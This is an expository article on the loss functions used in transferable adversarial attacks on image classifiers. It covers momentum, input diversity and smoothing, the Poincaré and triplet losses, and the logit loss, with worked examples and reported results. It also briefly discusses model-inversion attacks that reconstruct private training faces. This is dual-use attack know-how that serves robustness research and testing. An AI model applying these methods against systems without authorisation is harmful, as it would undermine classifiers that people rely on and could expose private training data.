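# Loss functions for transferable adversarial attacks

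## Transfer attacks and what the loss does in them

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a machine-learning model make an error. Many adversarial examples are transferable, meaning that an image built to mislead one classifier often misleads another with different weights or a different architecture. A transfer attack uses this property to test a classifier whose internals the tester cannot see. The tester builds altered images on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and then tries them on the unseen classifier, called the victim model. Results on the surrogate are white-box results, and results on the victim are black-box results. The transfer rate is the share of examples that achieve their aim on the victim. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu,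 Chen and colleagues (2016) found that images built on public models also misled a commercial classifier whose architecture and training data they did not know.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives one particular wrong label, the target class, which the tester picks beforehand. Both kinds of attack must keep the change to the image within a perturbation budget, in this literature usually 16 out of 255 intensity levels for each pixel value. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept to budgets of 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

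A successful transfer shows a weakness in the victim model, but a failed one may show only that the attack was poor. A tester who overlooks this will overestimate the victim's robustness. Researchers therefore study the loss, which is the number the attack raises or lowers as it alters the image. The tester can compute the loss only on the surrogate model and has to use it as a proxy for success on the victim, whose gradients are unavailable.

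### The basic attack

A classifier gives each class a raw score, its logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss, L(x, y) = −log p_y, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a chosen class y. An untargeted attack raises this loss for the true class, while a targeted attack lowers it for the target class.

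Kurakin and colleagues' procedure, now usually known as the iterative fast gradient sign method, works as follows for an image x, a budget ε and a step size α:

1. Start from the unaltered image, x₀ = x.
2. Feed the current image xₜ to the surrogate and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry of g and move each pixel value by α in that direction: x′ = xₜ + α · sign(g). A targeted attack subtracts instead of adding.
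4. Clip the result: xₜ₊₁ = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′)). This pulls back any value that has left the budget or the valid range from 0 to 255.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reran more than a hundred attacks on the same 1,000 images. Its settings are typical of current practice, with a budget of 16 levels, a step size of 1.6 levels, and 10 steps for untargeted attacks or 300 for targeted ones.

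This loop uses the loss only in step 2, and step 3 keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant therefore changes nothing. A new loss can help only by changing the sign of the gradient at some pixels.

### Momentum, resizing and smoothing

Most published experiments add one or more of three devices to the loop, whatever loss they study.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced momentum. They replaced the current gradient gₜ with a running total, mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁, and stepped along the sign of m. They divided each gradient by ‖gₜ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, because gradients differ a good deal in scale between iterations and the largest would otherwise dominate the total. Transfer peaked at a decay factor μ of about 1, where all past gradients count equally. With Inception-v3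 as surrogate and Inception-v4 as victim, momentum raised the transfer rate from 22.8% to 48.8%.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced random resizing, also known as input diversity, in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. At each step, with probability 0.5, they resized the image to a random side length from 299 up to 330 pixels, padded it with zeros to 330, and computed the gradient through that copy. On the same pair of models, adding this to an attack with momentum raised the transfer rate from 36.6% to 63.9% and left white-box success at 99.9%. The gain depends on the surrogate. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) found that resizing at every step raised average transfer from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate had gone through adversarial training, which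 trains a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them.

Gradient smoothing began as a way to make one perturbation work on many slightly shifted copies of an image. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) set out to maximise the weighted sum Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ L(Tᵢⱼ(x), y), where Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i and j pixels. With shifts of up to 10 pixels each way, that would take 441 gradients per step. But a convolutional network responds almost identically to an image and a slightly shifted copy, so the gradient at the copy is close to the gradient at the original. Every term then contributes the same gradient, shifted back and weighted. Adding up weighted shifts of one array is a convolution, so the attack can compute one gradient and blur it with a small kernel. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, adding smoothing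 to momentum left the transfer rate from ResNet-50 to the convolutional network VGG-16 at 57.9% and reduced it on Swin, a vision transformer, from 28.1% to 19.0%. Smoothing raised the rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model before classifying them, so it seems to be useful against defended models rather than in general.

### One step by hand

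Suppose a surrogate with three classes gives logits of 2, 1 and 0 for an image whose true class is the first. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The cross-entropy for the true class is −log 0.665, or 0.408.

The loss can be written as −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so its gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot label, which is 1 at the chosen class and 0 elsewhere. Here the gradient is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). Raising the loss means pushing the first logit down and the other two up, with nearly three times as much weight on the second as on the third because the second class has the higher probability.

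These weights determine how the attack changes each pixel. Suppose that raising pixel A by one level changes the three logits by −0.02, +0.01 and +0.03, and that raising pixel B changes them by +0.01, +0.03 and −0.01. By the chain rule, the loss gradient at each pixel is the sum of these effects multiplied by the weights, which is about 0.012 for A and 0.003 for B. Both are positive, so an untargeted step of two levels raises both pixels. If the effects stay linear, the logits become 1.98, 1.08 and 0.04, and the probability of the true class falls from 0.665 to 0.645. This drop is small, but it comes from changing only two pixels, and an attack can change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image.

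If the third class is the target, the gradient on the logits becomes (0.665, 0.245, −0.910), and the pixel gradients are −0.038 for A and 0.023 for B. The attack now lowers the loss, so it increases A and decreases B. The target class's probability rises from 0.090 to 0.102.

Pixel B also shows that two losses can move the same pixel in opposite directions, even with the same image, model and aim. An untargeted attack that only lowered the first logit would move B down, because raising B raises that logit. Cross-entropy moves B up, because doing so raises the second logit even more. The weights that cross-entropy puts on the logits also change during the attack. Once the target class has a probability near 1, every entry of the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero, which causes trouble in long targeted attacks.

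### Why success on the surrogate may not carry over

Published transfer rates use different denominators. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, count only the examples that fooled the surrogate and report the fraction that also fool the victim. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) does the same for both untargeted and targeted attacks. Wang and colleagues divide by all examples. If 800 of 1,000 images fool the surrogate, 400 of those fool the victim, and another 20 fool only the victim, the first method gives 50% and the second 42%. The rate also depends on whether it includes images the victim misclassifies without any attack. For one victim, resizing lowered the transfer rate from Jiang and Chen's adversarially trained surrogate by 16.2 percentage points when they counted all images,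 and by 19.0 when they counted only those the victim had classified correctly. A fair comparison needs the same denominator, among other things. These rates count near misses as failures, so some work also reports the rank of the true or target class.

An attack can succeed far more often on the surrogate than on the victim. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, adversarial images crafted on ResNet-50 with the plain iterative attack had a success rate of 99.6% on ResNet-50 (white-box), 36.5% on VGG-16 and 7.5% on a vision transformer.

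One explanation is overfitting. Models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries, but each also has regions of misclassification that the others lack, and an attack that greedily follows one model's gradient can end up in such a region. Dong and colleagues proposed this explanation in the momentum paper. They compared building an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data and transfer as generalisation. In their experiments, the plain attack transferred less as the number of steps rose from one to ten, while the momentum attack continued to transfer well. However, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that multi-step attacks transferred better than single-step attacks for most pairs of models, especially similar models, but worse when VGG networks were surrogates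 for ResNets and DenseNets. How much an attack overfits seems to depend on how different the two models are.

A second explanation is that the surrogate's gradient differs from the victim's. Liu and colleagues reported that the gradients of different ImageNet models are nearly orthogonal even though their decision boundaries align well. Wu and colleagues attributed part of the mismatch to noise, because each network's gradient fluctuates sharply between neighbouring inputs in its own way. They tested this by averaging the gradient over 20 copies of the image, each with random noise added. The averaged gradient was closer to the victim's, and using more copies brought it closer still. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, averaging raised the transfer rate of five-step attacks from 85.9% to 97.6% with a ResNet-20 as surrogate and a DenseNet as victim. This is fairly direct evidence that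 noise in the surrogate's gradient harms transfer, although the averaged attack used 20 times as many gradients.

Models may also rely on different parts of the picture. In the smoothing paper, Dong and colleagues compared maps of the image regions that drive each prediction. The maps were similar among ordinary models but different for defended ones, so a perturbation concentrated in the regions the surrogate is sensitive to may have little effect on a defended victim.

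Similarity between models can't fully explain transfer, because it is symmetric, while an attack can transfer much better in one direction than the other. Wu and colleagues' iterative attack transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 at a rate of 58.7%, but from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 at only 15.9%. Good results for a loss in one direction are therefore weak evidence that it will work in the other.

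### Why targeted attacks transfer less easily

An untargeted example succeeds if it leaves the victim model's region for the true class, so on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it can land in any of the other 999 regions. A targeted example must land in one particular region, and that region must lie in roughly the same direction from the image in both models. In the three-class example, the untargeted attack succeeds once the second or third class overtakes the first, while the targeted attack needs the third class to overtake both of the others.

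The measured difference is correspondingly large. Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples built on a single model with 2016 methods almost never kept their target label on another model. A year later, the momentum attack was run on six surrogates with a budget of 48, three times the usual one. Its targeted success rate was at least 99.5% white-box, between 11.4% and 17.6% on ordinary victims outside the six, and less than 1% on adversarially trained ones. Results have improved since, but unevenly. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports that a cross-entropy attack using a single ResNet-50 as surrogate had targeted success rates of 44.9% on DenseNet-121, 30.5% on VGG-16 and 3.9% on Inception-v3. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) measured targeted transferability for individual inputs and found a mean of 0.02, with no input above 0.6.

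Wang and colleagues' benchmark allows a closer comparison because it includes both untargeted and targeted versions of some attacks. One attack shuffles and rotates blocks of the image before computing each gradient. When transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, it had a success rate of 96.8% untargeted and 27.2% targeted. Against a vision transformer, the rates were 54.3% and 4.4%, even though the targeted runs had thirty times as many steps.

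The number of possible outcomes may itself affect transfer. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a study of speech recognition, points out that an attacker who wants a particular five-word transcript is choosing among about 10²⁶ possibilities, compared with ten labels on CIFAR-10. It hypothesizes that attacks with more precise targets transfer less well, even where white-box success stays high.

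### Where the objective can change

Gu and colleagues write the general problem as maximising a loss on the surrogate, averaged over random transformations of the input, within the budget. With a few more terms the same expression covers every loss discussed below:

maximise over x′ in S: average over θ and T of D(h_θ(T(x′))) − λ · R(x′)

Here T is a transformation such as resizing, θ is the weights of a surrogate, and the remaining symbols mark five places where a designer can change the attack. Wang and colleagues' review lists only some of these changes under "advanced objective function". It puts methods that seek flat regions under gradient-based attacks and a Bayesian method under ensembles, although these methods also change the quantity that the attack maximises.

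- The function of the class scores, D. Cross-entropy is the default. Alternatives use the raw logit of one class, the gap between two logits, rescaled or normalised scores, or a distance in hyperbolic space.
- The layer where the attack measures distance, h. It can be the final logits or the internal features of an earlier layer.
- An added penalty, R, with weight λ. It can, for instance, count against a perturbation whose loss drops as soon as the perturbation changes slightly.
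- The set searched, S. Normally S contains every image within the budget. A stricter version admits only images near a manifold, a lower-dimensional set in which natural images are assumed to lie.
- The model or models averaged over, θ. There may be one surrogate, several, or many drawn from a probability distribution over one network's weights. Where the averaging happens matters as well: when Dong and colleagues attacked three models together and held out Inception-v3 as victim, the momentum attack transferred at 87.9% with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses.

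## Hyperbolic distance and the triplet term

In a targeted attack, the cross-entropy gradient fades as the surrogate becomes confident in the target class. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) argued that targeted examples transfer poorly partly because of this, and partly because a loss that only pulls towards the target class can leave the image close to its true class. The paper proposed a distance from hyperbolic geometry to address the first problem and a triplet term to address the second. Both helped in the paper's 20-step experiments, but much of the advantage disappeared when other researchers ran the attack for longer.

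### Noise curing

In an attack with momentum, a new gradient changes the step at a pixel only if it is large enough to change the sign of the running total there. Suppose the first ten gradients at a pixel are +1 each and the total does not decay. If the surrogate then becomes confident and the next ten gradients are only −0.05 each, the total falls from 10 to 9.5, and the pixel keeps moving in the old direction for the rest of the 20-step attack. If the next ten are −2 each instead, the total turns negative at the sixth. Li and colleagues use the term "noise curing" for the first outcome, in which old gradients dominate the total and successive steps become nearly identical.

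The usual momentum formula divides each gradient by its size, which prevents the extreme case by making late gradients count as much as early ones. Li and colleagues object that this gives a nearly vanished gradient the same weight as a strong one. The division also solves only part of the problem, since with a decay factor of 1 the twentieth gradient is still only one of twenty contributions. Gu and colleagues write in their survey that momentum from the early steps still overpowers the rescaled gradient.

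To show this, Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations during an ordinary momentum attack and found it very high in the last few steps. If they compared whole perturbations, some of this similarity is unavoidable, because one more small step hardly changes a perturbation that already contains many. The lower similarity with their own loss is more informative, though both curves are averages over only ten images. Li and colleagues consider noise curing harmless or even useful in an untargeted attack, where the image only has to keep moving away from a decision boundary. In a targeted attack, the image has to reach a particular minimum, and a fixed direction may miss it.

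Their algorithm therefore leaves out the division and adds the raw gradient to the total:

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + gₜ

This makes the size of the gradient matter, unlike in the basic attack. The change would make noise curing worse with cross-entropy, so it only makes sense with a loss whose gradient does not fade.

### Distance in the Poincaré ball

Hyperbolic space is a space of constant negative curvature, in which the room around a point grows exponentially with distance from it. The Poincaré ball is a way of fitting such a space inside an ordinary ball of radius 1. The distance between two points u and v in the ball is

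d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length and arccosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. Near the centre this behaves much like ordinary distance, apart from a factor of 2. Near the surface the denominator approaches zero and distances grow without limit. A point halfway from the centre to the surface is at a distance of 1.10 from the centre, a point at radius 0.99 is at 5.29, and a point at radius 0.9999 is at 9.90.

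Li and colleagues use this as a distance between the surrogate's output and the target label, after adjusting both. They divide the logit vector by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, because logits can have any size. The result, u, has a Euclidean length below 1 unless only one logit differs from zero. (Dividing by the Euclidean length instead would put every output exactly on the surface.) The one-hot target label also lies on the surface, infinitely far from every point inside, so they subtract 0.0001 from its entries and replace any negative result with zero. For three classes with the first as target, this gives v = (0.9999, 0, 0). The attack lowers the Poincaré loss, d(u, v).

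If the normalised logits are (0.6, 0.2, −0.2), then ‖u‖² = 0.44 and ‖u − v‖² = 0.240. The value inside the arccosh is about 4,285 and the loss is 9.06. If the attack moves the normalised logits to (0.9, 0.05, −0.05), then ‖u‖² = 0.815 and ‖u − v‖² = 0.0150. The value inside the arccosh falls to about 811 and the loss to 7.39.

### How the gradient behaves

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, give the full derivative. Writing α for 1 − ‖u‖², β for 1 − ‖v‖² and γ for the value inside the arccosh, the gradient for class c is

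∂d/∂u_c = 4 · (α(u_c − v_c) + u_c‖u − v‖²) / (α²β√(γ² − 1))

When γ is large, as in both examples, β cancels and this is very nearly

2(u_c − v_c) / ‖u − v‖² + 2u_c / (1 − ‖u‖²)

The first part pulls the output towards the target label and gets stronger as the output approaches it. The second pulls the output back towards the centre of the ball and gets stronger near the surface. In the example, the gradient on the normalised logits roughly triples, from (−1.2, 2.4, −2.4) to (−3.6, 7.2, −7.2).

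The cancellation also means that the small constant hardly affects the attack. Making the constant ten times smaller adds about 2.3 to the loss but leaves the gradient almost unchanged, unless the output is extremely close to the label.

The gradient on the raw logits is divided by the L1 norm again, because the chain rule passes through the normalisation. The following table compares the result with cross-entropy, assuming an L1 norm of 10.

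| Raw logits (first class is the target) | Poincaré loss | Its gradient on the logits | Cross-entropy gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, −2 | 9.06 | −0.14, 0.21, −0.21 | −0.018, 0.018, 0.0003 |
| 9, 0.5, −0.5 | 7.39 | −0.11, 0.97, −0.97 | −0.0003, 0.0002, 0.0001 |

The cross-entropy gradient shrinks by a factor of about 66 between the two rows, while the Poincaré gradient grows by a factor of about 3.6. All of that growth is in the two non-target classes, and the third entry has the opposite sign from cross-entropy. Because the label vector has zeros outside the target class, the Poincaré loss raises negative non-target logits towards zero, whereas cross-entropy lowers every non-target logit. The attack's goal does not require raising non-target logits that are already low.

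The output can get close to the surface with three classes, but usually not with ImageNet's 1,000, because the L1 norm adds up all 1,000 logits and the target class's share of it stays small. If every other logit has an absolute value of 1, raising the target logit from 1 to 40 moves its normalised value only from 0.001 to 0.038, and the loss from 9.90 to 9.83. The gradient on the target logit barely changes, from −0.0020 to −0.0019, while the cross-entropy gradient goes from almost −1 to practically zero. On these figures, the steep growth of distance near the surface, which was the reason for choosing hyperbolic space, has little effect on ImageNet. The loss does provide a gradient that doesn't vanish, but simpler losses do too.

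Li and colleagues' own measurement fits this fairly well. Again averaged over ten images, the size of the gradient at the pixels fell over 20 steps with cross-entropy and grew mildly with the Poincaré loss.

### Pushing away from the true class

A triplet loss, which comes from metric learning, pulls an example towards one reference point and pushes it away from another. Here the example is the surrogate's logit vector, l, and the reference points are the one-hot labels of the target class and the true class:

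L_trip = max(0, D(l, target) − D(l, true) + m)

The distance D is 1 minus the absolute cosine of the angle between the logit vector and the label, which makes it independent of the size of the logits. Since a one-hot label picks out a single logit, the term simplifies to

L_trip = max(0, (|l_true| − |l_target|) / ‖l‖ + m)

Li and colleagues set the margin m to 0.007 and added the term to the Poincaré loss with a weight of 0.01.

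These numbers are small, but the term can still matter early in an attack. With 1,000 classes again, the true class's logit at 20, the target's at 1 and all the others at an absolute value of 1, the weighted triplet term pushes the true class's logit down about two and a half times as hard as the Poincaré loss does. It also increases the upward pull on the target's logit by about a seventh. Once the target's logit exceeds the true class's by 0.007 times the length of the logit vector, about a quarter of a unit here, the term is zero and contributes no gradient. In a long attack this is likely to happen within the first few steps, so the triplet term cannot keep driving the image away from its true class.

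### Results after 20 steps

Li and colleagues tested the losses on 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images with six ordinary classifiers, three from the Inception family and three ResNets. They attacked the averaged logits of five models and used the sixth as the victim, repeating this until each model had been the victim once. The budget was 16 levels and the step size 0.8, just enough to reach the budget in 20 steps. All attacks used random resizing. The average targeted success rates were as follows.

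| Loss | On the five surrogates | On the held-out victim | On the victim, with gradient smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.2% | 29.1% | 30.6% |
| Poincaré | 85.2% | 35.9% | 38.3% |
| Poincaré and triplet | 88.2% | 38.0% | 39.4% |

The Poincaré loss accounts for most of the improvement. The triplet term raised the transfer rate on all six victims, by 0.2 to 4.0 percentage points. The Poincaré loss alone produced more examples that reached the target class, but also more that the victim still classified correctly. Adding the triplet term reduced the number still classified correctly.

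These figures do not isolate the effect of the loss, because the new attack also removed the division from the momentum formula. A fairer test would have run each loss both with and without the division.

The gains were much smaller on adversarially trained victims, even though the surrogates now included the other adversarially trained models. With resizing alone, cross-entropy succeeded 0.5% to 1.1% of the time on the three victims and the full loss 1.2% to 1.5%, a difference of four to seven images out of 1,000. Gradient smoothing helped far more than the new loss. On one adversarially trained Inception-v3, smoothing raised the cross-entropy rate from 0.7% to 13.7%, and the new loss added another 4.4 points. On the other two victims, the full loss with smoothing reached 14.6% and 8.4%.

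### The re-test with more steps

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, questioned the 20-step limit. Researchers had carried it over from untargeted attacks, which converge quickly, but Zhao and colleagues found that targeted attacks keep improving for much longer. Stopping at 20 steps therefore compares losses before the attacks have converged. The limit also saves little computation, since 300 steps took about three seconds per image on a single graphics card.

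They compared cross-entropy, the Poincaré loss with the triplet term, and a third loss that raises the target class's logit and has a constant gradient with respect to it. Every attack used momentum, resizing and smoothing, with a perturbation budget of 16 and a step size of 2. One experiment repeated Li and colleagues' setup, with five surrogates and one held-out victim, and others used a single surrogate. The table gives transfer rates after 20 and 100 steps, and also after 300 steps for single surrogates.

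| Surrogate and victim | Cross-entropy | Poincaré and triplet | Target logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models to the sixth (average) | 51.6 / 87.7 | 56.8 / 84.4 | 57.8 / 88.1 |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
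| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 7.7 / 10.8 / 10.9 | 6.7 / 8.3 / 7.7 | 13.5 / 35.3 / 38.7 |
| DenseNet-121 to Inception-v3 | 1.9 / 3.3 / 3.5 | 2.1 / 3.0 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 6.9 / 7.6 |

In the ensemble experiment, the Poincaré attack beat cross-entropy on all six victims after 20 steps, by 5.2 points on average, but trailed it on all six after 100 steps, by an average of 3.3 points. The 80 extra steps raised cross-entropy's transfer rate by 36 points, about seven times the Poincaré attack's lead at 20 steps.

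The single-surrogate results do not follow the same pattern. With ResNet-50 as surrogate and DenseNet-121 as victim, the two losses are level after 20 steps, and the Poincaré attack is 12 points ahead after 300. It also keeps a smaller lead on the other two victims. With DenseNet-121 as surrogate, it does worse than cross-entropy on all three victims after 100 and 300 steps. With VGG-16 or Inception-v3 as surrogate, neither attack exceeds 3.5%, which is too low to tell the losses apart. The better loss therefore depends on the surrogate as well as the number of steps, and a test with only one surrogate could favor either loss.

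### Dissimilar architectures and unlikely targets

In the usual ensemble experiment, the surrogates always include models closely related to the victim. When the victim is ResNet-101, for example, the surrogates include ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. All three losses reach success rates of about 85% or more after 100 steps, which leaves little room for differences. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, in which no surrogate shared an architecture with the victim. The target-logit loss was clearly the best, and the Poincaré attack sometimes did worse than cross-entropy.

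They suggest that the growing Poincaré gradient makes the steps too large, so that the attack overshoots the minimum on the uneven loss surface of a mixed ensemble. This is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. Each step moves a pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of a sign, so a larger gradient can't produce a larger step. It can only give recent gradients more weight in the momentum total, and the momentum formula in the re-test includes the division that also removes this effect. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues suggested that hyperparameters chosen for similar models may not suit dissimilar ones. That explanation seems more plausible, though they did not test it.

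The choice of target class also affects the comparison. For each unaltered image, Zhao and colleagues ranked all 1,000 classes by the model's score and chose targets at different ranks. The second-ranked class is the highest-scoring wrong answer, and the 1,000th is the least likely according to the model.

| Rank of the target class before the attack | Cross-entropy | Poincaré and triplet | Target logit |
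|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy is the best of the three losses when the target is the second most likely class and the worst at every other rank shown. It falls steadily further behind the Poincaré attack as the target becomes less likely, trailing by 13.1 points for the least likely class. The rates in the middle of the table are close to those for ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 after 300 steps, so this test may have used a pair of models on which the Poincaré loss does well anyway. Even so, a test that uses only easy targets would rank the losses incorrectly for most other targets.

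### What the re-test settles

The re-test refutes the claim that the Poincaré loss with the triplet term is generally better than cross-entropy. In the setting where Li and colleagues demonstrated its advantage, the loss worked faster, but cross-entropy did better once both attacks had time to converge. The re-test also gives little reason to choose the loss over the plain target logit, which did better after 300 steps for all single-surrogate pairs. On Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, the targeted success rates over 100 images were 7% for cross-entropy, 8% for the Poincaré attack and 18% for the target logit.

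The observation that the cross-entropy gradient fades still holds, since it follows from the formula. The finding that the Poincaré loss can transfer better than cross-entropy after many steps also holds, at least from a ResNet-50. Zhao and colleagues tested the distance and the triplet term only together, so they did not show which of the two helps or harms. They also did not repeat the experiments on adversarially trained victims.

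One of their experiments directly tests whether noise curing explains the Poincaré attack's advantage. They started from random noise, removed the perturbation budget, and optimised each image for 200 steps towards a random target class. They also left out momentum, which earlier work had found harmful in this setting. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, cross-entropy had a success rate of 69.3%, the Poincaré attack 88.1% and the target logit 84.1%. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the rates were 54.1%, 67.8% and 74.2%. The Poincaré attack beat cross-entropy by 18.8 and 13.7 points, larger margins than for the same pairs with a budget. Without momentum there are no old gradients to dominate new ones, so noise curing cannot be the reason for this lead. The gradient of the Poincaré loss must also point in a different and sometimes better direction, as one would expect from the loss's effect on the individual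 logits.

Zhao and colleagues also recorded the loss during attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, averaged over 100 images. The cross-entropy loss quickly approached zero, while the Poincaré loss stayed almost constant with a small oscillation. This follows from the arithmetic for 1,000 classes, where even a large rise in the target logit barely changes the distance. A tester therefore cannot judge from the Poincaré loss whether the attack has converged, and should track the target logit or the success rate instead.

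### Later uses of hyperbolic distance

In 2022, Struppek and colleagues adopted the Poincaré loss for model inversion, which reconstructs images typical of a class in a classifier's private training data, such as the face of one person. Their attack adjusts the input of an image generator until the classifier under attack assigns the generated face to the chosen person. A separate classifier, trained on the same data, then tests whether the face resembles that person. It assigned 93.95% of the images to the chosen person when the attack used the Poincaré loss, and 76.02% when it used cross-entropy. The separate classifier has much the same role as a victim model, so this is some evidence that the loss helps on unseen models. But the attack has no perturbation budget, and the loss's largest lead over cross-entropy in the re-test also came without one.

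Even in model inversion, a simpler loss soon overtook the Poincaré loss. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) compared it with a max-margin loss, which raises the target logit relative to its strongest rival. It found that the max-margin loss had a steadier gradient and kept raising the target logit, whereas the logit levelled off with the Poincaré loss, whose value was almost constant. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) listed the Poincaré loss among the remedies for vanishing gradients, but rated the max-margin loss as the most effective and built on it. *Breaking the Black-Box* (2024) still considered the Poincaré loss alongside cross-entropy and max-margin.

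Later work on transfer attacks treats the Poincaré loss mainly as a first solution to the fading gradient. *S⁴ST* (2024), which improves targeted transfer by rescaling images, describes a progression from the Poincaré and triplet losses to the target logit and then to softened versions of cross-entropy. The idea behind the triplet term has lasted better than the hyperbolic distance. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient Competition* (2025) describes an attack that moves the example into the target class's region and away from those of other classes. It reports targeted transfer rates 16.1% higher on convolutional networks and 21.4% higher on vision transformers than similar earlier attacks. The attack combines several new components, so the figures do not show how much moving away from other classes contributes.

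Some classifiers now use hyperbolic geometry too, representing images in hyperbolic space, and researchers have begun to attack them. *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks* (2024) found that a 20-layer Poincaré ResNet resisted a single-step attack about as well as its ordinary counterpart, while a 32-layer one resisted it noticeably better. The two kinds of network also made different mistakes under attack. *Angular Gradient Sign Method* introduces an attack for hyperbolic networks that splits the gradient in hyperbolic space into a radial part, which changes an image's depth in a hierarchy, and an angular part, which changes its meaning. The attack uses only the angular part.

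If hyperbolic geometry makes a classifier more robust, it may also make it less accurate. *Curvature Under Attack in hZACH-ViT* (2026) compared four output layers on three medical-image datasets. The Poincaré layer had the lowest white-box attack success rate in all 12 combinations of dataset and budget, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. However, it was the least accurate layer on unaltered images from all three datasets.

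## Raw target scores and rescaled cross-entropy

The loss that did best in the 2021 re-test leaves out softmax altogether. Zhao and colleagues had the attack maximise the target class's raw score, which is the same as minimising

L = −z_t

The logit loss is the negative of the target's logit. Its derivative is −1 with respect to that logit and 0 with respect to every other logit, however confident the surrogate is. The gradient with respect to the pixels still varies, because each pixel's effect on the target's logit changes as the image changes.

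However, the logit loss ignores every class except the target. In the earlier three-class example, the logits were 2, 1 and 0, and raising pixel B by one level raised the first logit by 0.01 and the second by 0.03. If the first class is now the target, the logit loss raises B even though this narrows the target's lead, whereas cross-entropy lowers B. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) identifies this as a cause of poor transfer, because the loss does not suppress the true class's logit, which may rise along with the target's. The paper proposes a balanced logit loss that uses both logits.

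Another approach is to keep cross-entropy, which does take account of rivals, and rescale the logits so that its gradient doesn't fade.

### Why the margin stops growing

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, traced the fading gradient to the last layer of the network. A classifier computes each logit from its final features φ, the numbers it holds just before the output, as z_i = W_i · φ + b_i, where W_i is the weight vector of class i and b_i a constant. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to these features is

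∂L/∂φ = −Σ p_i (W_t − W_i)

where the sum runs over the rivals of the target class t. Lowering the loss therefore moves the features towards the target's weights and away from each rival's, in proportion to that rival's probability. Once the surrogate is confident, every rival's probability is close to zero and so is the whole sum.

With two classes and a logit margin of m, only one term remains, and its factor is 1/(1 + eᵐ). At a margin of 10 this is about 0.000045. Dividing the logits by a temperature T changes the factor to

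(1/T) · 1/(1 + e^(m/T))

which is about 0.024 at the same margin when T is 5, more than 500 times as large.

Weng and colleagues also tracked the logits of 50 images during attacks on a ResNet-50, measuring the target logit's average margin over the 20 highest non-target logits. With cross-entropy, the margin grew quickly for a few steps and then stopped. After that, the target and non-target logits fell together, which leaves cross-entropy unchanged because softmax depends only on differences between logits. The margin stopped growing slightly later with the Poincaré loss and triplet term. It kept growing with the logit loss, although that loss also raised the non-target logits considerably. Transfer to VGG-16 followed the same order, with cross-entropy lowest and the logit loss highest.

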